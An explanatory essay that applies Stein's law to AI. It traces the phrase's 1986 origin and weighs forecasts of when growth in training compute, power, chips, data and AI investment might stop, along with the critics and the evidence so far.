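# Stein's law applied to AI trends

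## What Herbert Stein said and what follows from it

Stein's law is the statement that if something cannot go on forever, it will stop. Herbert Stein (1916–1999), an American economist, made the remark about American deficits. He chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president on economic policy, from 1972 to 1974. The same argument now appears in debates about artificial intelligence. The computing power and money behind AI models have grown roughly exponentially for years, meaning by about the same percentage in each period, and many AI forecasters assume that past rates of change will continue. Critics correctly answer that nothing can keep multiplying forever, but less follows from this than it seems.

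### The wording and its date

Stein used the sentence in January 1986 at a symposium for the 40th anniversary of the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress. Barry Popik's *If something cannot go on forever, it will stop*, a page that collects early uses of the phrase, quotes the line from the hearing record, where Stein presented it as "a remarkable conclusion" he had recently reached. He applied it to the ratios of federal debt and the country's foreign debt to gross national product (GNP, roughly the yearly income of a country's residents). He argued that neither ratio could rise forever, so both would stop rising.

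Thomas Oliphant quoted the sentence in the Boston Globe on January 26, in an article about the growing debt. Stein's book *Washington Bedtime Stories*, from the same year, includes a version of it and adds that people who never do anything they cannot go on doing forever "will never do very much." In a June 1989 article on the problems and "not-problems" of the American economy, Stein called the sentence "Stein's Law" and wrote that he had offered it to comfort people worried about the trade and budget deficits. In a 1997 column for the online magazine Slate, he described it as "first pronounced in the 1980s."

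The earliest known record of Stein's exact sentence is from January 1986. The only trace of an earlier version is a mention of his Wall Street Journal article "My Foreign Debt" of May 10, 1985, in an editor's note on Irwin Collier's website. The note introduces Walter Heller's *Public Policy and the American Economy* (1986), an address from the first evening of the same symposium. Everything Everywhere's *Eponymous Laws* dates the law to 1976, but Stein's own dating contradicts this and no quotation from the 1970s has turned up to support it.

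### A reason not to panic

Stein meant the law as reassurance, though later writers often quote it as a warning. It came from a discussion of the balance-of-payments deficit, the amount by which what a country pays to foreigners exceeds what it receives from them. In the Slate column, he explained that he was answering people who think that if something cannot go on forever, someone must act to stop it, even immediately. He reasoned that if the deficit really was unsustainable, it would end without a program to end it.

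Stein also had a reason for calm that was separate from his law. Econlib's *Herb Stein on Balance of Payments* quotes an encyclopedia entry in which he called the fear of a payments deficit groundless, partly because the accounts balance once they include every transaction, and partly because a deficit would not necessarily hurt anything. His calm depends a good deal on the deficit being harmless, because knowing that it will end is little comfort if the deficit or its ending does harm.

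Benjamin Friedman (2005), in *Deficits and Debt in the Short and Long Run*, called the complacent reading "the Perverse Corollary of Stein's Law", the view that when government deficits are large, "nothing need be done because something will be done." But someone has to act for a budget deficit to shrink. Either a legislature raises taxes or cuts spending, or lenders refuse to keep lending and force the issue. The first outcome is gentler, but it requires the legislature to act before it has to.

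In *What Can't Continue Won't* (2026), Eugene Steuerle takes the same sentence as a reason for Congress to act. He lists five American policy paths that cannot continue. One is federal debt, which has grown faster than national income with few exceptions since 1974. Another is health care spending, where almost every federal program has been on such a path since at least 1965. Stein's law is consistent with both Steuerle's advice and Stein's. Whether to wait or intervene depends on the consequences of each, which the law does not cover.

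### What the sentence leaves open

The law is close to a tautology. If a process cannot continue forever, it must stop at some point, but it does not follow when. Stein seems to have known this. WIST's *Quotations by: Stein, Herb*, a page on a quotations site, attributes to him the quip that economists can readily tell that a trend is bound to end but are "not so good at saying when it will stop."

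Stein's law also leaves open how a trend will end. It can flatten over decades or break in a week. "Stop" applies to the growth, not to the level already reached, so a debt that stops rising relative to income may stay at its peak for a generation, fall, or start rising again after a pause. Steuerle's "few exceptions" since 1974 are pauses of this kind. The law also leaves open how much damage the ending does. A government that trims its deficit over ten years and one that loses its lenders in a month both fit Stein's sentence, though the effects on the people living under them would be very different.

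Everything of substance is in the word "cannot," which people use for at least three different claims.

People who say a trend cannot go on forever sometimes mean that continuing would be arithmetically impossible. For example, health care spending cannot outgrow national income forever, because a part cannot become larger than the whole. This kind of limit is certain, but it is often so far away that it hardly constrains anyone's plans.

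More often they mean that continuing would be unaffordable. Debt builds up over many years, so arithmetic doesn't prevent it from exceeding 100% of a year's income. The limit comes from lenders. Martin Wolf, the Financial Times columnist, described the mechanism in a 2024 column that The Irish Times carried: lenders who see more risk demand higher interest, and if interest rates rise above the economy's growth rate, the debt becomes harder to sustain, which keeps the perceived risk high. The limit can therefore move when lenders change their minds.

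People who say a trend cannot continue may also mean that people will not accept it. Steuerle's example is the "no new tax" pledge, influential among Republicans for about four decades, which permits tax cuts but rules out tax increases. The government could collect more revenue, but enough legislators have promised not to vote for it. A political limit can be far below what is affordable, and an election can change it.

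All three limits apply to AI. Spending on data centers cannot exceed the output of the whole economy, investors could refuse to pay long before that point, and a government could forbid a project that investors were eager to fund. A critic who argues that growth in AI "cannot continue" has to say which limit they mean, because the three would stop growth at very different levels.

### The time to a ceiling

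How much the height matters depends on the speed of growth. Suppose that a quantity now makes up a share *s* of some total, that the ceiling on this share is *C*, and that the share multiplies by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years the share is *s* × *g*^*t*. Setting this equal to *C* and solving for *t* gives

t = ln(C / s) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The factor *g* belongs to the share and not to the quantity itself. If a debt grows 6% a year in an economy that grows 4%, the share grows by 1.06/1.04, or about 1.9% a year.

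American federal debt is a convenient example. Wolf quotes projections by the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's non-partisan budget agency, in which debt held by the public reaches 116% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2034 and 172% in 2054. The ratio therefore grows by about 2% a year. At that rate, it would reach 200% of GDP about 28 years after 2034 and 300% about 48 years after. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the level at which lenders would balk, and this modest disagreement about the ceiling moves the date by two decades.

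Misjudging the ceiling by a factor of ten shifts the date of reaching it by ln(10)/ln(*g*) years, regardless of the present share. The shift is about 116 years for a share that grows 2% a year, and about 4 years for one that grows 71% a year, which is closer to the recent pace of AI spending. At 71% growth, a share would take nine months to go from 200% to 300%, compared with 20 years for the debt.

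The usual complaint about Stein's law, that it is useless without a date, is much stronger for slow trends than for fast ones. A forecaster needs a fairly precise estimate of the ceiling to give a useful date for the end of slow growth, but even a crude guess narrows the date to a few years when growth is very fast. Those few years may still matter a great deal to an investor, or to anyone trying to work out how capable AI systems will become before the growth ends.

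The formula is itself an extrapolation, since it assumes that the growth rate stays fixed until the ceiling is reached, and growth may well slow earlier. If the ceiling is right, the formula gives the latest date at which growth at the present rate can end.

### Longer than expected

Economists' main objection to the law is that people are bad at recognizing what cannot go on. Scott Sumner reversed the law in a 2015 post on The Money Illusion, *If something can't go on forever . . . it will*. His main example is Australia, where he lived in 1991 and heard economists argue that the country could not run current account deficits of 4% of GDP forever. The current account covers trade and investment income, and a country with a deficit must borrow from foreigners or sell them assets. Sumner answered "yes it can," because Australians could keep selling foreigners Gold Coast condos in exchange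 for cars.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose that Australia borrows 4% of GDP from abroad every year while its GDP, measured in money, grows 5% a year. Its foreign debt keeps growing in dollars, but as a share of GDP it rises towards 80% and levels off, because at that level new borrowing of 4% of GDP adds 5% to the debt, matching GDP growth. Lenders might still refuse to lend at 80%, but a constant deficit does not imply that debt will keep rising relative to GDP. In 1986 Stein was careful to claim only that debt could not rise forever *relative to GNP*, which allows a deficit to last indefinitely.

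Sumner's other case is a forecast that failed. In January 2009, during the financial crisis, the economist Willem Buiter argued in the Financial Times that the United States had lost the trust that allowed it to pay foreign investors low returns. He expected investors around the world to dump dollar assets, and his best guess was that this would happen in two to five years. By 2015 it had not happened. Sumner thinks Buiter had concluded that the country deserved to be punished, and let emotion get in the way of logic. A simpler explanation may be that the ceiling was the patience of foreign lenders, which Buiter had no way to measure.

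One of Sumner's readers accused him of reasoning "if not now, then never," and pointed to Citigroup, the American bank, which went from record highs in late 2006 to de facto bankruptcy in less than two years. This seems a fair reply about Buiter. A forecaster who misses the date has misjudged the timing, but the event may still come, and Sumner allowed "maybe eventually." The objection doesn't apply to the Australian case, where the error was thinking the trend was unsustainable at all.

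Wolf accepts the law but is struck by how long it can take to apply. Stein wrote about the trade and budget deficits in 1989, and 35 years later, Wolf observed, "they have still not stopped." He still expects investors to resist further rises in American debt eventually, which would lead to inflation and a global monetary mess. He would prefer governments to start adjusting soon and go slowly, but he puts the chances of that close to zero. Wolf also cites the late economist Rudiger Dornbusch's remark that things in economics take longer to happen than people expect and then happen faster than they thought possible. If Dornbusch was right, a trend's long survival is poor evidence that it is safe, and the trend may end without first slowing enough to give warning.

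Daniel Davies (2003) proposed two corollaries to Stein's law in *Iron Laws Of The Universe*. The first is that whatever is bound to end will last much longer than people expect. The second is that the first still applies after you have taken it into account. A reader gave the example of investors who correctly predicted that the bubble in internet stocks would burst, but who bet against them in about 1998 and went broke because the bubble kept growing for another year and a half.

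These maxims come from memorable cases, and nobody seems to have counted the trends that ended on schedule or early. Taken literally, Davies's second corollary implies that every forecast of an ending is too early, even one that already allows for delay, which can't be true. But the cases do show that a person can be right about a trend's limit, or at least that it has one, and still lose everything by being wrong about when the trend will end.

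### Who has applied the law to AI by name

Writers on AI seem to use Stein's argument far more often than they name it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, is a good example. Much of the industry's investment rested on scaling laws, measured regularities that link a model's prediction error to its compute, data and size. "I always knew it couldn't last forever," Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. This is Stein's premise almost word for word, though Marcus doesn't name him. Marcus also had more specific grounds: he had argued in 2022 that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature, and that getting better at predicting words is not the same as comprehension. Neither point implies a date when the trend would end, but in February 2025 he told readers to expect a major market correction, "possibly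 soon." Spending on AI has continued to rise since.

Stein's name appears at the margins of the debate about AI. WIST's *Stein's Law (1980s)* (2004) records an incoming link from "The AI who was God," a column in Wendy Grossman's technology series net.wars, so the law has at least appeared by name in writing about AI. In a comment on Marcus's November 2024 post about diminishing returns, a reader argued that improvement in AI must eventually slow and quoted a version of the law, crediting it to a science fiction author whose name the reader had forgotten. A follow-up comment gave Stein's name. The reader had also conceded that such trends can last a long time, citing Moore's law, the trend of improvement in computer chips, which in its various versions had lasted more than fifty years.

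## How long computing power and data for AI can keep growing

Researchers have already applied Stein's argument to AI's computing power and predicted when its growth would have to stop, and most of those dates have passed. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the training compute of the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5x a year. Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold over the period. At the pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, it would have risen sevenfold.

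Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, argued that this trend had a few years left at most and might already be over. They wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They explain in a note that by "unsustainable" they mean the trend itself cannot continue, though they don't name Stein.

### The 2022 forecast and its outcome

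Lohn and Musser gave three reasons: cost, the supply of chips, and the difficulty of coordinating many processors.

They worked out the cost in most detail. At Google's cloud prices, a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million to train. The cost would have passed the $13.25 billion spent finding the Higgs boson in May 2023 and US GDP in June 2026. Cheaper computing would have barely delayed the point at which the cost passed US GDP, moving it to November 2026 if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two.

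They estimated that about 35 million AI processors reached data centers each year. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trend line would have needed every processor in every data center for three years. Even if the supply were ten times their estimate, the trend would have lasted only one more year.

Coordination was a problem because the largest models no longer fit on one processor. Developers split each model across many processors, which must constantly pass results to one another. Megatron-Turing, a large language model from 2021, ran on 4,480 processors, with each copy of the model spread over 280. Lohn and Musser thought the resulting congestion was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

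Those who said the trend in OpenAI's analysis of training compute could not last were right, and it had already ended. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, found in *Training compute of frontier AI models* that growth among the largest models slowed to about 4.2x a year around 2018, roughly when OpenAI published its analysis. OpenAI's chart also ended with AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go and used most of its training compute to simulate games. Epoch treats it as an outlier that makes the earlier growth look faster.

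If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest model in March 2023 would have used roughly 80 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month. The largest known training run as of mid-2026 is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5×10²⁶ calculations, according to Epoch AI. At Lohn and Musser's prices, that run would cost about $2.6 billion, around a ten-thousandth of the cost that the old trend implied for 2026.

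But growth remained much faster than they expected. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at 5x a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Lohn and Musser had expected progress to come more from better algorithms and specialized applications, and they advised governments to put research talent ahead of computing power. That advice depended on their forecast of computing growth, which was too low. The other two obstacles they identified also eased somewhat. They had noted that the price of computing had hardly fallen since 2017, but performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. And xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster of over 100,000 chips, more than twenty times as many as Megatron-Turing used.

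A trend can stop, in Stein's sense, when a slower exponential replaces it, but the slower one can't last forever either. If training compute had grown 5x a year from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the cost of training would pass US GDP around 2030 at Lohn and Musser's prices, or around 2034 if chips improved by 49% a year throughout.

### Training time, construction, chips and power

Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs, which are close to their limit. Epoch AI estimates that training time for leading models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms will overtake them. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027 (90% confidence interval 2025 to 2029). If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from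 5x a year to about 3.6x.

To keep up 5x growth without longer runs, developers would have to enlarge their clusters 5x a year. The world's stock of AI chips is growing more slowly than that, so they can do this only while their share of it is small. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimated that one leading training run occupied about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it ran. If clusters grow 5x a year and the stock grows 2.3x, a single run would occupy a quarter of world capacity after three years and all of it in under five. If the stock triples every year, as it did in 2025, a run would occupy a quarter after about four and a half years and all of it after about seven.

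Whole companies face a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

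Bigger projects take longer to build, and in 2025 Epoch AI argued that this alone would slow the growth of compute. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. It needs about half a year to buy up to $1 billion worth, one to two years to build a $3 billion data center, and four to five years to build the new chip factory that a $300 billion investment might require. Investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer projects also delay their decisions. Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year, and at that rate would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Accounting for longer construction times moved the projected date to about 2035.

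Epoch was confident about the direction of this effect but said it could be about half as large. xAI had built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, far faster than the usual one to two years. The slowdown has not appeared yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its recent findings, shows OpenAI's spending on compute growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x as of November 2026, and the record for the largest data center doubling every seven months. Epoch had also expected Meta's Hyperion data center in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to have more than twice the capacity of today's largest by January 2028. The longest delays on Epoch's list, for new chip factories, apply at a scale that no single company has reached, so the argument may still prove right.

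Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from August 2024, has the most detailed estimates for power and chips. Epoch estimated how large a training run each constraint would allow by 2030, and concluded that about 2×10²⁹ calculations was feasible. It expected power to run short first, then chips. The last column below applies the time-to-ceiling formula to those estimates, starting from Grok 4's release in July 2025 and assuming 5x growth.

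| Constraint | Largest training run feasible by 2030 (calculations) | When 5x growth would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Power (US data centers combined) | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ | 2027 to 2030 |
| Data, including images and video | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² | 2028 to 2033 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ | 2028 to 2031 |
| Delays within the training process | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² | 2030 to 2033 |

These dates are rough because the ceilings are estimates for 2030 and will be lower before then and higher afterwards. Still, the 100-fold range in Epoch's estimate for power shifts the date by only about three years.

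The final row is a version of Lohn and Musser's coordination problem. Each training step has to wait for the one before it, so adding processors eventually stops saving time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that serious difficulty starts at 2×10²⁸ calculations, which 5x growth would reach in late 2027, and that there is a hard limit at 2×10³¹. Developers might get past these levels by processing much more data in each step.

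### Nesov's case for a long slowdown

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, considered what would happen after spending stopped growing. He estimated that the computing power of the largest training systems was rising 3.55x a year, with about 2.35x coming from increased spending and the rest from chips that did more per dollar. If spending kept growing at that pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he found borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably could not happen unless AI had become far more capable by then.

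Once spending levels off, computing power grows only as fast as chips improve, about 1.4x a year. Nesov calculated that training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

One reader objected that chipmakers' profit margins would collapse if demand stopped growing, making compute cheaper. Nesov replied that this would shorten the 22 years by less than three. The same reader estimated long-run growth at 1.56x a year, allowing for more chip production as well as better chips. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years. With Epoch's latest figure of 49% a year for growth in chip performance per dollar, it takes 19. None of these corrections changes the conclusion much. The weak point is the assumption that spending will level off around 2028, which depends on what AI earns by then.

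Even in Nesov's scenario, compute keeps growing exponentially. Epoch likewise sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, since companies that spend the same amount every year still add to their stock of chips.

### Public human text

Developers train language models mainly on text that people have written, which is in limited supply. The current version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. A token is a word or part of one, and averages about 0.8 English words. Villalobos and colleagues judged that only 10–40% of web text is good enough to use, but that repeating it could stretch the supply up to fivefold, which gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had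 grown 2.4x a year. If that growth continued, they would match the stock a little over four years later. The paper gives a median date of 2028 and a range from 2026 to 2032.

By 2025, Nesov notes, the developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout had disclosed datasets of 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. Some critics of scaling had believed in 2024 that developers were already near the limit of good data, which was premature, at least for the quantity of text.

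Nesov nevertheless expects text to run short sooner than the usual estimates suggest. Many recent models activate only a small part of their network for each token. This saves compute, but these models need up to six times as much text per active parameter to make the best use of a given amount of compute. He estimates that a large model of this kind would ideally train on 400 trillion tokens in 2026 and 1,400 trillion in 2028 or 2029. The second figure would mean repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times, which he doubts would work well.

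The main change since 2024 is that models produce much of their own training material. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as with software that has to pass tests. Epoch's 2025 report estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only tens of millions of tokens of human data to train its R1 model to reason, and generated trillions of tokens from them. Epoch concluded that human text might run out before 2030, but that data as a whole would not if either synthetic data or images and video prove useful enough.

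It was unclear in 2025 whether this kind of training teaches models anything new. Nesov pointed to a study in which reasoning models beat the models they were built from when each had one attempt at a problem, but lost when each had dozens or hundreds. This suggested that the training mostly helped models find answers they could already reach. But Epoch's index of AI capabilities has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Part of the gain may come from letting models compute for longer before they answer, but the approaching limit on human text has not slowed progress so far.

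### What slower growth in compute would cost

Slower growth in compute matters because each improvement takes so much more of it. Toby Ord, a philosopher, worked through the arithmetic in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In OpenAI's original scaling law of 2020, a model's prediction error *L* falls with training compute *C* as

L = k × C^(−0.05)

where *k* is a constant. To halve the error, a developer has to multiply compute by 2^20, or about a million. Halving it again takes another factor of a million.

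If compute grows 5x a year, it rises a million-fold in less than nine years, which is enough to halve the error. The error then falls by about 8% a year. At the 1.4x a year that Nesov expects after 2028, halving the error takes 41 years, and it falls by less than 2% a year. The error falls by a steady percentage each year only if compute grows exponentially, so any slowdown in that growth directly slows the improvement.

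However, few users care about prediction error, which is a technical measure. A follow-up study by CSET instead estimated how the share of AI-written programs that work rises with the training budget. Raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share from about 65% to 75%, while a billion-dollar model would reach only 80% and a trillion-dollar model 90%. But the best results already exceeded those figures, because people had found better ways to use existing models. Ord also allows that AI's economic value may rise much faster than its technical scores. The last few percentage points of reliability could be worth more than all the earlier ones if they let a company hand a whole job to AI.

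### Better algorithms as a substitute

The main reply to forecasts of a slowdown is that developers can get more out of the same compute. Epoch estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by about 3x a year (range 2x to 6x). Ord objects that this lowers the constant in the scaling law but not the exponent, so each further improvement still takes the same proportional increase in compute. He is right, but a constant that improves 3x every year has the same effect as 3x annual growth in compute. If compute grew only 1.4x a year and algorithms kept improving at 3x, the error would halve in about ten years, instead of 41 with compute growth alone.

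This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace without fast growth in compute, which is doubtful because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this dependence to forecast the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes half the time. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

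In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and efficiency improves at a rate set by the compute available for experiments. In the long run, algorithmic progress is therefore proportional to the growth of experimental compute. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute growth halves, algorithmic progress slows too and cannot make up the difference, so growth in the time horizon also halves.

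Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted, though it leveled off somewhat among the largest models. They then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend implies, and 80% of the time seven years later than that trend implies. The delay is greater for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

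METR introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In that paper, it expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but thought developers would partly make up for this by investing more in algorithms.

Recent evidence favors the milder view. According to Globaia's summary of METR's November 2026 assessment, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping the researchers. Whitfill and colleagues left researchers' work out of their main model but sketched a version that includes it. In that version, progress slows less than compute growth does, as long as research work keeps growing quickly.

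## Whether AI investment can keep growing

Computing power can grow at its recent pace only while companies pay much more for it every year. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on long-lived assets (capital expenditure) in 2025, mostly data centers and chips. By October 2026, they planned to spend $720–740 billion that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Charles Fitzgerald, 2026), which tallies the companies' quarterly reports. The upper figure is 80% more than they spent in 2025.

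### How soon spending would outgrow the economy

US GDP is about $32 trillion, so $740 billion is roughly 2.3% of it. If spending keeps growing 80% a year while GDP grows 5%, its share of GDP will grow by a factor of 1.80/1.05, or about 1.71, each year. By the time-to-ceiling formula, spending would then reach 10% of GDP in 2.7 years and all of GDP in 7.0 years, in about 2033.

The 2.3% is somewhat too high because part of the money goes to data centers in other countries. Epoch AI puts the US share at about 70%, which lowers the figure to 1.6%. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports an estimate of about 2% from the research firm TS Lombard, which counts more companies. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Isabel Juniewicz, 2026) gives only 0.8% for the first quarter of 2026. This estimate, made for Epoch,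 uses national statistics and includes computer purchases only where they exceed the pre-boom trend.

| Starting share of US GDP | Years to 6.6% | Years to 10% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (the four companies, worldwide) | 2.0 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| 1.6% (their US spending) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| 0.8% (Juniewicz's narrower measure) | 3.9 | 4.7 | 9.0 |

If estimates of the present share differ by a factor of three, the dates differ by only two years. Faster economic growth wouldn't delay them much either. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, infer from companies' investment that AI may greatly raise GDP growth. But even if GDP grew 10% a year instead of 5%, spending would catch up with it in under eight years.

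The American housing boom peaked in 2005 at the 6.6% shown in the table, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing* (Torsten Slok, 2026). The telecom boom peaked at 1.2% in 2000. Both ended far below any arithmetical limit, and the AI boom probably will too, because lenders or voters are likely to object first.

### The $10.3 trillion projection

The most widely discussed projection of the AI boom already assumes that investment growth will slow sharply. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that investment in US data centers, including their equipment and power supply, will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. This averages 3.63% of GDP a year, a larger share than canals, railroads, electrification or highways took.

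Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, started from the cost of a single 200-megawatt campus. The building costs about $2.2 billion, the power infrastructure $0.4 billion and the computing equipment $5.6 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion. He then used data on thousands of existing and planned projects to estimate that companies would finish 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, which would cost $7.5 trillion at this price. They would spend the other $2.8 trillion by 2032 on projects they finish later. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) adds that he assumed companies would never complete a further 227 gigawatts, about 43% of the pipeline.

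Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft put the total at $8.2 trillion, using a simpler calculation that multiplied 200 gigawatts by the cost of a campus. According to *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, by the economist Shane Greenstein (2026), the October version puts it at nearly $9 trillion, or 3.2% of GDP. Greenstein objects that this is a scenario, which works out what follows from a set of assumptions, and that a forecast would have to allow for bottlenecks, prices and politics. He considers it plausible that companies will build only half as much. That would be 1.6% of GDP, about the share that the four companies' US spending has already reached.

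If the four companies kept increasing their spending by 80% a year, their total would pass even $10.3 trillion by early 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection leaves about $9 trillion for the years after 2026, or $1.5 trillion a year if spread evenly. At that rate, annual spending would nearly double from its 2026 level and then stop growing.

### Lenders and local opposition

In *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, Paul Krugman (2026), a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted on October 29 that a shortage of money and public hostility will make companies postpone or cancel many of their announced projects. He doesn't name Stein, and he goes further than Stein's law by saying what he expects to stop the growth.

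His financial argument starts from AI companies' growing need to borrow. Until late 2025, they paid for their investment almost entirely out of past profits, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog. Since then, their spending has outgrown their income. The four largest spenders' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion, and it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. S&P Global Ratings expects negative free cash flow across six large companies in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

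Krugman thinks lenders are growing nervous about AI companies. The price of insurance against default has risen sharply since the summer for several of them, most of all CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Oracle is also under strain. He doubts that profits will justify the spending, partly because cheaper Chinese models are good enough for many customers. This is good evidence about the weaker borrowers, but the four largest spenders have other profitable businesses to borrow against. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company could fund its plan.

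Krugman says most Americans oppose new data centers anywhere in the country, not just near their homes. Local governments increasingly refuse permits, and New York State has introduced a one-year moratorium on large new data centers. Officials have repeatedly rejected a gas pipeline that would power Project Jupiter, Oracle's huge project in New Mexico. Krugman expected the November elections to make politics less friendly to data centers. Two weeks later, EconoTimes reported that the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, was seeking a pause on new construction.

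So far, opposition has not made forecasters more cautious. In July, Inside Climate News reported that nearly every major project faced opposition and that BloombergNEF had raised its forecast of data centers' electricity demand in 2035 by 83%. A company that loses a permit in one county can often build in another, though a pause across Texas would be harder to avoid. Krugman concedes that neither obstacle is likely to stop AI investment completely, but predicts that they will "greatly slow it down."

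### Whether the spending can pay for itself

Krugman only touches on profits, but Servaas Storm made them central to his case almost eleven months earlier in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (2025). Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argued that the strategy of building ever larger models "must fail" and that the investment bubble will pop. He gave four reasons: AI will earn too little, companies will borrow against chips that soon become obsolete, they cannot build data centers fast enough, and larger models bring diminishing returns.

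His argument about revenue is the most detailed. OpenAI had said it would spend $1.4 trillion on computing infrastructure. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that to support this, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow 2.4-fold every year, from about $13 billion in 2025 to $983 billion in 2030. The consultancy Bain estimated that the whole industry would need $2 trillion a year by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short. JP Morgan's estimate was much lower: a 10% return would require $650 billion a year indefinitely. The required revenue depends a great deal on how much companies build and what return their investors accept.

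Storm also argued that the cost of running AI models was outpacing revenue. The price of a million tokens fell from $20 in late 2022 to about $0.40 in August 2025, but a typical business query grew from under 220 tokens in 2021 to about 22,000 in 2025. If a query uses 100 times as many tokens at a fiftieth of the price, it costs twice as much. Storm cited estimates that OpenAI spent $12.4 billion on running its models over seven quarters and earned at least $6.8 billion. He concluded that it lost about $5.6 billion. Because the revenue figure is a minimum, that is the most it could have lost on these estimates, not counting other costs.

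An arithmetic error weakens his account of demand. He writes that 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 4 million people, pay for it, but the correct figure is 40 million. At the $20 a month he cites, 40 million subscribers would pay $9.6 billion a year, which is most of OpenAI's revenue and three times what he attributes to paying users. His claim that OpenAI had little paid demand from outside the AI industry therefore looks wrong.

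His point about obsolete chips is harder to dismiss. He expects chips to lose their economic value within two or three years, while Google told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally last six years. If three years is right, each year of use costs twice as much as Google records in its accounts, and a loan of more than three years will outlast the value of the equipment that secures it.

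### The evidence from sales

Demand for chips has not weakened yet. Less than three weeks after Krugman's prediction, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to the news agency Xinhua. But this revenue comes largely from the technology companies' capital expenditure, so it doesn't show whether that spending will be profitable.

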